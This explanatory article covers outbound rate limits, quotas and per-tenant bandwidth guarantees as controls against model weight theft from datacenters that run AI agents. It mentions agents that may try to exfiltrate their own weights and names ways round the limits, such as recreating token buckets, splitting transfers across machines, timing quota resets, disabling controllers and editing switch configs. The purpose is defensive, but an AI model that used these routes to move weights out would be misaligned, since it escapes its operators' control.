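# Rate limits on data leaving datacenters that run AI agents

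## What is an outbound data limit, and what is it for?

An outbound data limit caps how much data can leave a computer system, or how fast. Network operators have long used such limits to share capacity among customers. Security researchers and AI developers now propose them to make it slow or impossible to copy a large AI model out of the datacenter that runs it. A leading model is a very large file, while most of its output to users is text, which takes up little space, so a limit low enough to hold back the file might still let the text through.

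Egress is data that leaves a system, so what counts as egress depends on where the system's boundary is. That boundary may be the edge of a single machine, a protected zone inside a datacenter, or the whole datacenter. A file copied from a locked-down server to a research cluster in the same building has left the server but not the datacenter. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research), Ryan Greenblatt would put the limit around the datacenter where the model answers queries. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for defending AI labs against the most capable states, puts it further in, at the edge of a weight enclave. A weight enclave is an isolated zone that holds the only machines with direct access to the model.

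In security, exfiltration is the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", a definition that the Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) takes from the US standards body NIST.

### What there is to take, and who might take it

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, concentrates on them because they embody everything costly in a model's development: the computing time, the training data and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy is cheap by comparison. Thieves need computers and a description of the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights. They don't have to keep the owner's monitoring or restrictions.

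The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed theft of this kind in the public record as of December 2025. RAND, which also counts leaks, had earlier cited press reports that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had been irretrievably leaked or stolen. The argument for limits therefore rests mostly on what an attacker could do, rather than on known thefts that a limit would have stopped.

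Many of these datacenters also run AI agents, programs in which a model can run code, call other software, and read and write over a network. A coding agent, for instance, may need to download software packages, look up documentation on the web and push its changes to a code repository. Each of these connections can carry data out as well as in, and an operator who cut them all would make the agent much less useful. RAND similarly points out that commercial developers can isolate a model only so far, because paying customers expect to reach it online at any hour.

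An outside intruder, an insider, or an agent might use those connections to move weights out. An intruder who breaks in over the network usually has to take the weights out over it too. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) models this situation. Its attacker has taken over the model server and can read the weights unencrypted, but has nobody in the building to copy them to a USB drive. A network limit suits this case best, because the network is the attacker's only way to get the weights out.

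Unlike outsiders, who have to get past a company's defences, insiders such as employees and contractors begin with legitimate credentials and know the systems, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft and warns that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. A rate limit can stretch those minutes to days or months if the insider sends a large file over the network. It can't stop an insider from walking out with a disk, so guards, searches and rules about who may touch the machines are needed as well.

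An agent may act on its own if training gave it aims its developer did not intend, or it may follow instructions that someone planted in a web page or file. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes attempts by models to exfiltrate their own weights among the threats from developers' internal use of AI. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat. Like an employee, an agent already has permission to work inside the perimeter, but it cannot physically carry a disk out. Without a human accomplice, it depends on the network as much as an intruder does.

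Besides stealing weights, an agent could leak a password, delete a database or attack another company's server, which all take little outbound data. A limit that works well against bulk theft may do nothing against these other harms, so the two risks need separate assessment.

### Caps, quotas, guarantees and allowlists

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses "egress limiting" as an umbrella term for rate limits, content quotas and enforced formats on outbound channels. A rate limit caps transfer speed, which network engineers measure in bits per second. File sizes are measured in bytes, and one byte is eight bits, so a link that runs at 8 megabits per second (8 Mbit/s) moves one megabyte (1 MB) each second.

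A rate cap limits how many bits can leave per second, while a quota limits the total that can leave over some period, such as a day. A cap of 1 Mbit/s lets out at most 10.8 GB in 24 hours. A quota of 10.8 GB a day allows the same total but does not control the pace, so a sender on a 10 Gbit/s link could use up the day's allowance in about nine seconds. Defenders who hope to catch a theft in progress would much prefer the cap because it slows the theft down.

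If a quota covers the whole time that a model is in service, and the permitted total is smaller than the model's compressed weights, a complete copy of the weights cannot leave through that channel. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a datacenter, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. A rate cap with no end date doesn't rule out the theft of a complete copy, because at any speed above zero the whole file can eventually get out.

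A bandwidth guarantee is the minimum rate that an operator promises a tenant (a customer, team or workload that shares the network) even when other tenants are busy. A tenant guaranteed 1 Gbit/s may be able to send much faster on a quiet network unless a cap, which sets a maximum rate, also applies. Network operators often configure guarantees and caps together, so people can easily mistake a guarantee for a security control.

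Caps and quotas limit how much data can leave, while an allowlist limits where it can go. A firewall with an allowlist passes traffic to approved addresses or services and drops the rest. If an agent may write only to one code-hosting site, the allowlist stops it from sending a file to an unknown server but does not limit how much it uploads to the approved site, where an accomplice with an account could collect the data. A cap would make a terabyte slow to send to any destination, but a stolen password is small enough to send at once. An operator can apply both controls to the same connection.

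### How long a theft takes

Every calculation about such limits starts from one relation:

time = size / rate

File size and sending speed must be in the same units, here bits. One terabyte (1 TB) is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 Gbit/s, which is 10¹⁰ bits per second, 1 TB takes 800 seconds to send. The table shows the sending times for three file sizes at three speeds.

| Outbound rate | 10 kB credential file | 1 GB archive | 1 TB of model weights |
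|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 8 millionths of a second | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | under a thousandth of a second | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 0.08 seconds | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

One terabyte is a round but reasonable estimate for the size of the weights. Redwood Research assumed about that size for a compressed GPT-4, and RAND describes frontier models as reaching terabytes. Cutting the rate ten-thousandfold, from the top row to the bottom, increases the time needed to steal the weights from minutes to months. The same cut makes no practical difference for the credential file, which might hold passwords or keys to other systems.

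The table applies to a thief who has the entire link and sends the file unaltered, but neither condition is likely. Compressing the weights first would shorten the transfer. But the thief must share the link with ordinary traffic and may have to disguise the data, both of which would lengthen it. Brown and colleagues account for these effects by dividing the compressed size by the outbound rate the thief can use. In their scenario, that rate is the data each user receives per day, multiplied by the number of user accounts the thief controls and by the share of the output that can hide stolen data.

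### When the delay is worth having

A cap helps when the thing it protects is much larger than what must legitimately leave. Greenblatt observed in the Redwood Research post that weights meet this condition, unlike most of what defenders try to keep secret, such as source code or the emails of dissidents. Brown and colleagues similarly note that an attacker must send far more data to steal weights than to steal an individual customer's records. Anthropic has introduced preliminary controls based on this principle. Thiergart and colleagues state in their draft that the operator needs other controls if the protected models are not substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

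Some of an AI company's valuable assets are too small for an outbound data limit to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the techniques and design know-how behind AI models lack a natural "size defense". The central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

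Even where the sizes are favourable, a cap only delays a theft. The delay helps if the defender uses it to notice and stop the theft, or if the data lose value in the meantime. How long a delay is enough depends on the purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares upload limits with a proposal to slow the links between groups of AI chips, so that nobody can train one large model across them. A transfer time of ten hours might be enough to discourage such training, but weights that a thief could take in ten hours would clearly not be secure.

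Brown and colleagues attach a probability to the first benefit, detection. They assume a fixed chance p that the defender discovers the theft on any given day, and count the theft as a failure if discovery comes before the last of the data is out. A theft that lasts T days then succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

If p is 5 percent, for illustration, the 22-hour theft in the table succeeds about 95 times in 100, and the 93-day theft less than once in 100. If p is 1 percent, the 93-day theft still succeeds about 39 times in 100, so a slow link gives little protection without decent monitoring. Using a fixed daily chance is a simplification that may well overstate the defender's chances, because it treats each day as independent. A blind spot that hid the theft on the first day will quite possibly still hide it on the ninetieth.

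Thiergart and colleagues have a more ambitious aim: a hardware cap that prevents the theft of weights even if nobody detects the attempt. A rate cap can do this only if the transfer would take longer than the weights stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long a technique stays valuable before others supersede or rediscover it, which may be weeks or years. Weights have a shelf life too. A three-month delay could deprive a commercial rival of much of the benefit if a better model comes out in the meantime. It would help less against misuse, because a model that could help build a weapon can still do so three months later.

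### An older version of the idea

Computer security standards have set tolerable leak rates before. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) was a standard for judging computers that handled classified information. One section covers covert channels, meaning any path that a program can exploit to pass information in violation of the system's security policy. In a timing channel, for example, one program varies its use of a shared processor, and a second program reads the message from changes in its own response times.

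Designers could not remove all such channels. Many were built deep into how the machines worked, and slowing them down often slowed legitimate users as well. The Department of Defense therefore offered figures for how much leakage to accept. It considered a channel of more than 100 bits per second "high", because many terminals of the day ran at about that speed, and a system that leaked data as fast as a common device could print it could hardly be called secure. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also asked that, wherever possible, systems be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could detect and correct a significant compromise.

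A modern egress cap takes a similar approach, in which the defender accepts that something may leak, limits the rate and monitors what remains, but it allows much higher rates. At 1 bit per second, a 10 kB file takes 22 hours to leave, and a terabyte takes about 250,000 years. Designers could aim for a rate close to zero, giving up some performance, because nobody needed covert channels for legitimate communication. A datacenter that serves customers or runs agents has to let legitimate traffic out. Even the slowest rate in the table, 1 Mbit/s, is a million times what the Department of Defense would generally accept, and it offers protection only because the weights are so large.

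## How does a datacenter enforce a limit?

A datacenter enforces a limit by counting outgoing data and holding back whatever exceeds the allowance. Counting is simple, but it is harder to put the counter where an attacker can't reach it and to enforce a single total across many counters.

### The token bucket

The standard counting rule is the token bucket algorithm. The limiter keeps a balance of credits for each sender. (Engineers call the credits tokens, but in AI that word also means a piece of text.) Credits accrue at a steady rate r until the balance reaches a maximum b, the burst allowance. Networks carry data in small units called packets, and sending a packet uses one credit per byte. If the balance covers the packet's size, the limiter lets the packet through and deducts the credits. Otherwise, it delays or discards the packet.

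The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives an example in which each packet uses one credit. The bucket starts full with four credits and gains one every three milliseconds. A packet arrives every millisecond, which is three times the permitted rate. The first five packets get through because of the saved credits, but the sixth exceeds the limit because only two-thirds of a credit remains when it arrives.

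Over any interval t, a sender can spend at most the credits it held at the start, which cannot exceed b, plus the credits that accrued in the meantime. The most that can leave is therefore

b + r·t

Suppose the steady rate r is 100 Mbit/s, or 12.5 MB per second, and the burst allowance b is 1 GB. At most 46 GB can leave in an hour, 45 GB from the steady rate and 1 GB from the burst allowance. Sending 1 TB at the steady rate takes 22 hours, and the burst allowance shortens that by only 80 seconds.

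Because the balance cannot exceed b, a sender that stays quiet all night cannot send the night's share in the morning, though it could under a daily quota. It can still send its 1 GB burst at the link's full speed, which takes less than a second at 10 Gbit/s. An operator can slow the burst by making traffic also pass through a second bucket with a higher rate than the first and a tiny burst allowance. If the second bucket's rate is 1 Gbit/s, the sender needs about nine seconds to use up its 1 GB.

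The Linux token bucket starts full, according to Arch Linux's *TC(8)*, a manual page for Linux's traffic controls. An attacker who can delete and recreate the limiter therefore gets a new burst allowance each time. With a 1 GB allowance, doing this a thousand times would release a terabyte.

### What happens to the excess

A limiter can delay excess packets until the sender has enough credits, which is called shaping, or discard them, which is called policing. *An Architecture for Differentiated Services* (Blake, Black and colleagues, 1998) defines both terms. Shaping disrupts programs less because their data arrives late but intact. However, it needs memory to hold the waiting packets, and once that memory is full, the limiter has to discard packets.

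Policing needs no such memory, but it relies on the sender to detect lost packets. Programs that use TCP, the protocol behind most Internet transfers, slow down and resend them. Programs that use the simpler UDP protocol may keep sending at full speed. This gets no more data out, because the limiter discards the excess packets, but it can clog the internal links that lead to the limiter. Shaping and policing both keep the total within b + r·t.

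Network engineers sometimes mark excess packets as low priority instead and let them through when the link has room. This helps manage congestion but doesn't prevent theft, because every marked packet could leave when traffic is light.

Limiters can also nest buckets. Suppose a site sets limits of 10 Mbit/s for each agent, 50 Mbit/s for each tenant and 200 Mbit/s for the whole site. A packet leaves only if the buckets for its agent, its tenant and the site all hold enough credits, and it uses credits from all three. Ten agents of one tenant could together send 100 Mbit/s under their own limits, but the tenant's bucket limits them to 50 Mbit/s.

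The agent's limit restrains a single faulty or hijacked agent, and the tenant's limit restrains a customer who starts hundreds of agents. The site limit matters most for preventing the theft of model weights, because a thief may control many agents and tenants at once. In this example, sending out a terabyte would take nine days at one agent's rate but only 11 hours at the site's rate.

### Where to put the limiter

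A limit's enforcement point is the component that applies it. Several components between an agent and the outside world could serve this role, and a different kind of attacker can defeat each one.

The nearest place to limit an agent's traffic is its own machine, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server, the host, with others). Agents often have administrator rights there so that they can install software, and an administrator can remove a Linux rate limit with one command. An agent might do this without meaning any harm, for example if someone asks it to find out why uploads are slow and it correctly identifies the limit as the cause. A limit here can slow a runaway upload, but it offers no security against the agent or anyone who controls it.

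The host connects its virtual machines to the network through a virtual switch, which is software that runs outside them. To defeat a limit there, an agent must break out of its virtual machine, or an attacker must gain administrator rights on the host. Some operators instead use containers, which use fewer resources than virtual machines but share the host's operating system, so a single flaw in that system can be enough to let an agent escape.

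Hosts can apply limits precisely. *BwE* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's Bandwidth Enforcer, which allocates capacity to thousands of services on the private network that links Google's datacenters. The paper argues that routers, which direct traffic between networks, are the wrong place to apply detailed policies. A router has only the information in a packet's header, which often does not show which job sent the packet. Google therefore modified Linux on its servers to label each packet with the task it came from, and it limits traffic on the host. This works well as long as Google controls its hosts, but an intruder who took one over could change both the labels and the limits.

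Some network cards have their own processor and can apply a limit themselves. The limit protects against a compromised host only if the host cannot reconfigure the card. Ordinary cards take their settings from the host's operating system, so an attacker who controls the host can change those settings.

The next place to enforce a limit is the switch, a separate device that connects the machines in a rack. A rack typically holds tens of machines (Noormohammadpour and Raghavendra, 2017). An attacker who controls all of them still can't change the switch's limit without its administrator password or a flaw in its software. But the switch has trouble telling apart two agents that run on the same host. It also carries a lot of traffic that never leaves the building. Noormohammadpour and Raghavendra's paper, *Datacenter Traffic Control*, cites an estimate from Cisco, a maker of network equipment,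 that internal traffic is more than three times the traffic entering or leaving. A cap on all traffic through the switch would therefore slow ordinary work inside the datacenter. A cap on only the traffic leaving the datacenter avoids this, but a thief could copy the weights to other racks first and send them out from there.

All outbound traffic should pass through the border gateway, the router or firewall where the site's network meets the outside. Blake and colleagues note that engineers typically put shapers and policers at such boundaries. One bucket at the gateway limits the whole site, however many servers an attacker controls. To get past the limit, the attacker has to compromise the gateway or find a route around it, such as a second Internet line or a maintenance network that the limit doesn't cover.

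The last enforcement point is the physical link. Greenblatt suggested in the Redwood Research post that upload cables should be physically unable to exceed a set rate, so that copying out the weights would take a long time even if all the monitoring failed. A link capped at 10 Mbit/s takes about nine days to carry a terabyte. If the hardware cannot go faster, no software attack can speed it up, and someone would have to go in and change the equipment. But many network ports can run at several speeds, and if software selects the speed, an attacker can select a faster one. The hardware cap in the SL5 draft would be enforced at this level.

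The most important consideration is who can change the limit, which the equipment's location does not always reveal. An agent that maintains the configuration files for the site's switches can raise their limits by editing a file, even if the switches are far from the agent's machine. Kumar and colleagues gave administrators one central place to set policy and to override it when it proves faulty. This is convenient in an emergency, but anyone who took control of it could lift the limits on hundreds of thousands of machines at once. An operator needs to ensure that the agent's credentials give no access to the limiter or to the system that configures it.

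Limits close to the agent can be precise, but limits further out are harder to tamper with. An operator can use both, limiting individual agents at the host and the whole site at the border.

### Why limits on each machine don't limit the site

Suppose an operator sets no limit at the border and instead gives each of 1,000 machines the limit from the earlier example, 100 Mbit/s with a 1 GB burst allowance. One machine would need about 22 hours to send a 1 TB file. If an attacker controls all 1,000 machines and gives each a different piece of the file, they can send a combined 100 Gbit/s and finish within 80 seconds.

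They may not need the 80 seconds, because their burst allowances add up to 1 TB. If each machine has a 10 Gbit/s connection and the outside link can carry the combined traffic, all the pieces can leave in under a second. According to *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, N senders, each limited to rate r and burst b, can together send at rate N·r with a burst of N·b, though the full combined burst occurs only if they all burst at the same instant. That would be a rare coincidence among unrelated customers, but an attacker could arrange it.

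Dividing the site's budget equally among the machines keeps total traffic within the limit but wastes most of the budget. If 1,000 machines share 100 Mbit/s, each gets 100 kbit/s, even when 990 of them have nothing to send. A single bucket at the border avoids this waste if all traffic leaves through one gateway. Large sites often have several exits, and companies may want one limit across several datacenters, so the limiters need a way to share a budget.

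### Sharing one budget

In *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007) describe limiters they built to enforce one limit across many sites. They wanted a cloud provider to be able to sell a customer a fixed amount of bandwidth across all its sites for a flat fee. Each limiter measures its own traffic many times a second and sends the result to a few other limiters chosen at random. Those pass on what they receive in the same way, so every limiter soon has an estimate of the total without a central controller.

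They tested two ways of using the estimate. In the first, global random drop, every limiter discards the same share of its packets. If total demand is 125 Mbit/s and the limit is 100 Mbit/s, each limiter discards 20 percent. In the second, flow proportional share, each limiter has its own token bucket and keeps adjusting its rate. A limiter gets a larger share of the limit when more TCP connections compete for bandwidth there.

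On a laboratory network with a total limit of 50 Mbit/s, flow proportional share kept total traffic close to the limit with as many as 490 limiters. Global random drop failed with more than 50 limiters because it needs fresh estimates of traffic, which changes very quickly. Flow proportional share uses the number of competing connections, which changes more slowly, so a slightly outdated estimate causes less error.

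Raghavan and colleagues also ran ten web servers across North America under a joint limit of 5 Mbit/s. When all the demand moved to four of the servers, an equal split let them use only 40% of the limit. Flow proportional share let them use all of it, though traffic occasionally exceeded the limit.

Sharing a budget in this way makes the limit somewhat less accurate and slower to adjust. In a test with two limiters and 5,000 connections, the two methods delivered 53 and 46 Mbit/s against a limit of 50, while a single token bucket delivered 51. In another test, flow proportional share took about eight seconds to divide the budget correctly after a new connection appeared. Some delay is unavoidable because a limiter cannot react to traffic elsewhere until it receives data about that traffic. An overshoot of 6 percent or a lag of eight seconds makes little difference to a theft that takes weeks.

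Lost communication is a more serious problem. If N limiters lost contact and each assumed that the others were idle, each might use the whole budget, and the total could reach N times the limit. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that a limiter should reduce its share as it loses contact with others, down to a minimum of 1/N of the budget. They left deliberate attacks to future work. A compromised limiter could let everything through, so each additional limiter gives an attacker another target.

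Google's Bandwidth Enforcer uses central controllers. Software on each host reports its traffic every five seconds to a controller for that job. The reports then pass through a controller for each cluster of machines to a global controller, which divides up the network's capacity and sends allowances back down. The controllers divide the capacity first by site, then by cluster, user, job and task. Hosts apply limits only to tasks, using token buckets to hold each task to its allowance.

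Kumar and colleagues measured how long a policy change takes to work. They let two users share a simulated 100 Mbit/s link, then changed the users' priorities. The new priorities took effect 40 seconds later. The change took 460 seconds without a feature that lets users keep an allowance larger than their current traffic. They considered tens of seconds reasonable for their network, whose heaviest users mostly copy large files. If a security limit took 40 seconds to restrain a machine sending at 10 Gbit/s, 50 GB would leave the datacenter in that time.

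Google built the system to share capacity efficiently, so several of its design choices would be wrong for a security control. It limits only about 10 percent of the groups of traffic it tracks, because those carry 94 percent of the data. An attacker willing to move data slowly would try to stay among the other 90 percent. When the controllers fail, hosts keep their last allowances for several minutes, after which the system in most cases removes the limits and relies on the network's normal congestion control. This keeps Google's services running, but in a security system it would give an attacker a reason to disable the controllers. A security limit should instead fall back to a low fixed rate, as Google's system does for some traffic, such as bulk copying.

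### Counting a quota

A quota needs a meter that adds up the bytes each sender has sent, and a rule for when the count starts again. If a daily quota of 10.8 GB resets at midnight, a sender on a 10 Gbit/s link can use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after, sending 21.6 GB in about 17 seconds. A rolling quota prevents this by counting the bytes sent in the previous 24 hours. The count also has to survive a restart of the meter, or an attacker could clear it by causing a crash.

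The meter should count everything that crosses the boundary, including packet headers and repeated packets, because a thief may be able to hide data in any of it. It also has to attribute the traffic to the right sender. If an agent saves a file to a shared storage service and the service copies the file to another site, the outbound bytes come from the storage service's machines, so a meter on the agent's machine would miss them. Kumar and colleagues let a shared service attribute its traffic to the user who requested it, which makes the count depend on the service reporting accurately.

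When many machines share a quota, they can exceed it if their usage reports arrive several seconds late. One remedy is for a central counter to give each machine an allowance in advance, such as 100 MB at a time, and deduct it from the remaining quota immediately. The machines together can then never send more than the quota, but some of the allowance will sit unused on machines that send little data.

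Once the quota runs out, the operator can block traffic, slow it down or just raise an alert. Only blocking caps the total, but it lets one runaway agent cut off everyone who shares its quota. Slowing traffic maintains a basic service, but the total keeps rising. An alert stops nothing until someone acts on it. Raghavan and colleagues report that Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, typically billed customers for their usage afterwards and stepped in by hand when demand far exceeded expectations. For a datacenter with valuable model weights, it makes more sense to send alerts early enough for staff to investigate before the quota runs out, and to block traffic when it does.

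### Checking one meter against another

An attacker who can't remove a limit may try to falsify the count of outgoing data. A second, independent meter makes this harder, because the two counts will differ unless the attacker falsifies both.

Google's system already makes this kind of comparison. Kumar and colleagues call the difference between the traffic measured on a link and the traffic that hosts report for it "dark bandwidth". They calculate it to avoid promising capacity that is already in use, but it could also expose a host that under-reports what it sends. Small thefts could still go unnoticed, because extra packet headers and incomplete reports also contribute to the difference. On a busy 10 Gbit/s link, an unexplained 1 percent is 100 Mbit/s, as much as the whole limit in the first example.

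Meters that measure the same cable should agree much more closely. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, proposed using optical splitters to send copies of the light in a fiber cable to several separate meters. Some of the meters could come from different manufacturing processes, so that a backdoor in one supplier's hardware would not affect them all. They could also stay off the Internet and show their totals on a display for staff to read, so that an intruder on the network could not change their counts. But a meter that only receives a copy of the traffic cannot stop it, so either someone has to read the display and cut the link, or the meter has to be connected to a switch that can cut it.

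## Do per-tenant bandwidth guarantees slow a data theft?

Researchers have designed many systems that guarantee each tenant a minimum share of a datacenter's network. These guarantees do little on their own to slow a theft, because they set no maximum rate. They become useful for security when the operator also caps the site's total outbound rate, because they then stop one tenant from using up the capacity others need.

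### Why tenants need a guaranteed minimum

Many datacenter networks cannot carry every machine's traffic at full speed at once. Noormohammadpour and Raghavendra explain that this much capacity is costly, so operators often assume most traffic will stay within a rack and build links between racks that can carry less than the machines in those racks could send together. When most traffic doesn't stay within a rack, tenants compete for the same links, and one that sends aggressively can slow down the others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Work-conserving Bandwidth Guarantees for Multi-tenant Datacenters via Dynamic Tenant-Queue Binding*, cite earlier research in which network performance varied by a factor of five or more without bandwidth guarantees.

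*Noisy Neighbor* (2025) measured a more extreme case, in which containers shared a network card. The card used RDMA, which lets machines read and write each other's memory directly. As one container opened more connections, its neighbour's bandwidth fell by up to 93.9 percent.

*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) reports that one tenant's bursts can also starve another tenant on the links that join AI accelerators into one large computer. These links run so fast that switches have little time or memory to manage each tenant's traffic. The paper describes isolating tenants with little overhead and without wasting capacity as an open problem.

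### What operators promise and how they keep the promise

Many designs use the hose model, in which each virtual machine gets a minimum rate into and out of the shared network. The tenant doesn't have to say in advance which of its machines will communicate with each other.

To keep this promise, the operator has to reserve enough capacity on every link that the tenant's traffic might cross. Suppose each machine has a guarantee of B, and a link separates m of the tenant's machines from the other n. The smaller group limits how much guaranteed traffic can cross, so the operator reserves

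B × min(m, n)

If ten machines are each guaranteed 50 Mbit/s and five are on each side of the link, the operator reserves 250 Mbit/s on it. If nine are on one side and one is on the other, 50 Mbit/s is enough. Where the operator places the machines therefore affects how many guarantees the network can support.

This calculation covers traffic among the tenant's own machines. To guarantee a rate to the Internet, the operator would also have to reserve capacity on the outside link.

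Liu and colleagues' system, QShare, first places the tenant's machines in the smallest part of the network that has room for them and enough unreserved bandwidth. It rejects the tenant if no such part exists.

QShare then relies on weighted fair queuing in the switches. Each tenant's packets wait in a separate queue, and the switch divides the link among the queues in proportion to their weights. If a queue is empty, the others get its share. This makes the scheme work-conserving, meaning the link never has spare capacity while any tenant has packets to send over it.

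A typical switch port has only eight queues, which may be fewer than the number of tenants using it. QShare therefore gives separate queues to tenants that want more than their guarantee and puts the rest in a shared queue. It reviews the assignments every few seconds.

Suppose tenants A, B and C each have a guarantee of 300 Mbit/s on a 1 Gbit/s link, and the port has only two queues. If A has the most to send, QShare gives A its own queue and puts B and C in the other, which has twice the weight. While B and C are idle, A can use the whole link. When they start sending, their queue immediately gets up to two-thirds of the link, which covers both guarantees.

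Rate limiters on the hosts can help tenants in the shared queue use spare capacity. An earlier system, ElasticSwitch, relied on host limiters alone and had to estimate how much bandwidth each pair of virtual machines needed. When Liu and colleagues tested their own version of ElasticSwitch, it left more than 300 Mbit/s of a 1 Gbit/s link unused.

A test of QShare used ten servers in two racks, with ten tenants sharing a 1 Gbit/s link between the racks. Each tenant was guaranteed 94 Mbit/s. When demand was predictable for a few seconds at a time, every tenant got at least its guarantee and the link stayed full. Average use of the link exceeded 91 percent even when demand was completely unpredictable. Transfers finished in as little as half the time they took under earlier systems.

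Liu and colleagues also simulated a datacenter with 1,024 servers, each running 100 virtual machines. Tenants averaged more than three times their guaranteed throughput, and this rose to about 50 times as more of them went idle. The extra speed greatly benefits customers, but it would also help a thief copy data out faster.

### Why the network has to count by tenant

Many networks share capacity by flow, where a flow is roughly one connection between two programs. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *ProNet*, point out that a tenant can then open more flows to get more bandwidth without paying for it. If one tenant has nine flows on a 10 Gbit/s link and another has one, equal shares per flow give the first tenant 9 Gbit/s. Sharing capacity by pairs of sender and destination has the same problem, because a tenant can connect to more destinations.

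ProNet instead counts the bytes that each tenant sends from all its hosts. The hosts report each tenant's usage to a central coordinator, every hundredth of a second in the tests. The coordinator averages the reports and sends back a target share, which the hosts enforce with token buckets. The system is designed to give each tenant the right total over time, so brief imbalances don't matter much.

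Yang and colleagues simulated 250 hosts and 48 tenants, some with twice the weight of the others. The lower-weight tenants averaged 1.24 Gbit/s and the higher-weight tenants 2.42 Gbit/s, close to the intended ratio of one to two. In their comparison of ProNet with HCSFQ, a system that enforces shares by making switches discard packets, HCSFQ achieved 78 percent of ProNet's total throughput.

ProNet is work-conserving too. Hosts raise a tenant's rate when they detect no congestion. In one test, a tenant with a third of the total weight had a 10 Gbit/s link to itself, then dropped to about 3 Gbit/s when the other tenant began sending. With an optional switch program that detects competition between tenants, ProNet stops limiting flows that face none. ProNet would therefore not limit a thief who found an empty link.

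A more recent system shares capacity without a coordinator. Wang and Ng (2025), in *Söze*, give each flow a weight and have switches stamp packets with the time they spent waiting in a queue. Every sender on a congested link sees the same delay, which indicates how much bandwidth each unit of weight should get. Senders adjust their speeds until flow k, with weight wₖ, reaches the rate

rₖ = wₖ / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ) × B

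where B is now the capacity of the link. A flow with weight 3 gets 75 percent of a link that it shares with a flow of weight 1. If the other flow stops, the formula gives the remaining flow all of B, whatever its weight.

Söze assigns weights to flows, so an operator who wanted to limit tenants would have to divide each tenant's weight among its flows. Otherwise, a tenant could again get more bandwidth by opening more flows. The hosts apply the weights, so an intruder who controls a host can ignore them.

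### How much a thief gains from idle capacity

Suppose ten tenants share a 10 Gbit/s outbound link, and each is guaranteed 1 Gbit/s. A thief controls one tenant and wants to send 1 TB. The table compares a work-conserving guarantee with a hard cap of 1 Gbit/s per tenant. It assumes that every busy tenant, including the thief's, sends as much as it can.

| Busy tenants | Thief's rate with a guarantee | Time to send 1 TB | Time under the hard cap | Capacity the hard cap leaves idle |
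|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours | None |
| 5 | 2 Gbit/s | 67 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 Gbit/s |
| 1 | 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 9 Gbit/s |

A per-tenant bandwidth guarantee slows a thief only when other tenants are busy, and the thief can wait for a quiet night. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the largest average gain in speed over the guaranteed rate was about fiftyfold, which would cut a 50-day transfer to one day. The simulation covered a network inside a datacenter, and the gain on an outside link would depend on how busy that link was.

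A hard cap prevents this speedup but leaves capacity idle. Liu and colleagues' simulation gives some idea of how much, because it compared QShare with static reservations, which hold each tenant to its guaranteed rate. With half of the tenants inactive, the median link was about 60 percent full under QShare and about 25 percent full under static reservations. An operator can avoid most of this waste by applying the hard cap only to traffic that leaves the datacenter and letting internal traffic use whatever capacity is free.

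Even the hard cap in the example lets a terabyte out in an afternoon. A cap that protects model weights would have to be far lower than the rates cloud customers usually expect.

### What guarantees add to a site-wide cap

Guarantees are more useful when the site has a tight cap. Suppose the site may send only 100 Mbit/s, and each of ten tenants has a guarantee of 10 Mbit/s. One tenant's agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps uploading the same log files through hundreds of connections. If the network shared capacity by connection, the agent could take nearly all of the site's allowance and cut off the other tenants. With per-tenant guarantees, each of the others can still send 10 Mbit/s whenever it needs to.

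In this arrangement, work conservation, which lets tenants borrow one another's unused share, doesn't weaken the site's protection because the total never rises above 100 Mbit/s. Stealing a terabyte therefore takes at least 22 hours. If the other nine tenants are using their full guarantees, the thief has only one tenant's share and needs about nine days.

Guarantees might also make a low cap easier to keep. If one faulty agent could use up the cap and cut off every customer, the operator would soon be under pressure to raise the cap or switch it off. Reserving some capacity for the monitoring system also makes sense, so that a flood of traffic cannot delay its alerts.

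A guarantee also gives the operator a baseline for spotting unusual traffic. In each review, QShare divides a tenant's traffic by its guarantee, using the host where that ratio is highest. It records any ratio above 1 as 1, because the ratio is used only to identify tenants that want extra capacity. A tenant at 1.1 times its guarantee and one at 50 times would both be recorded as 1, so a security monitor would need the uncapped ratio.

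Even the original ratio would be a weak warning, because work-conserving networks encourage tenants to exceed their guarantees. In the QShare simulation, an alarm set at the guaranteed rate would have gone off constantly. Comparing each tenant's outbound traffic with its past traffic would probably work better, or the operator could investigate any tenant that stays at a hard cap for hours.

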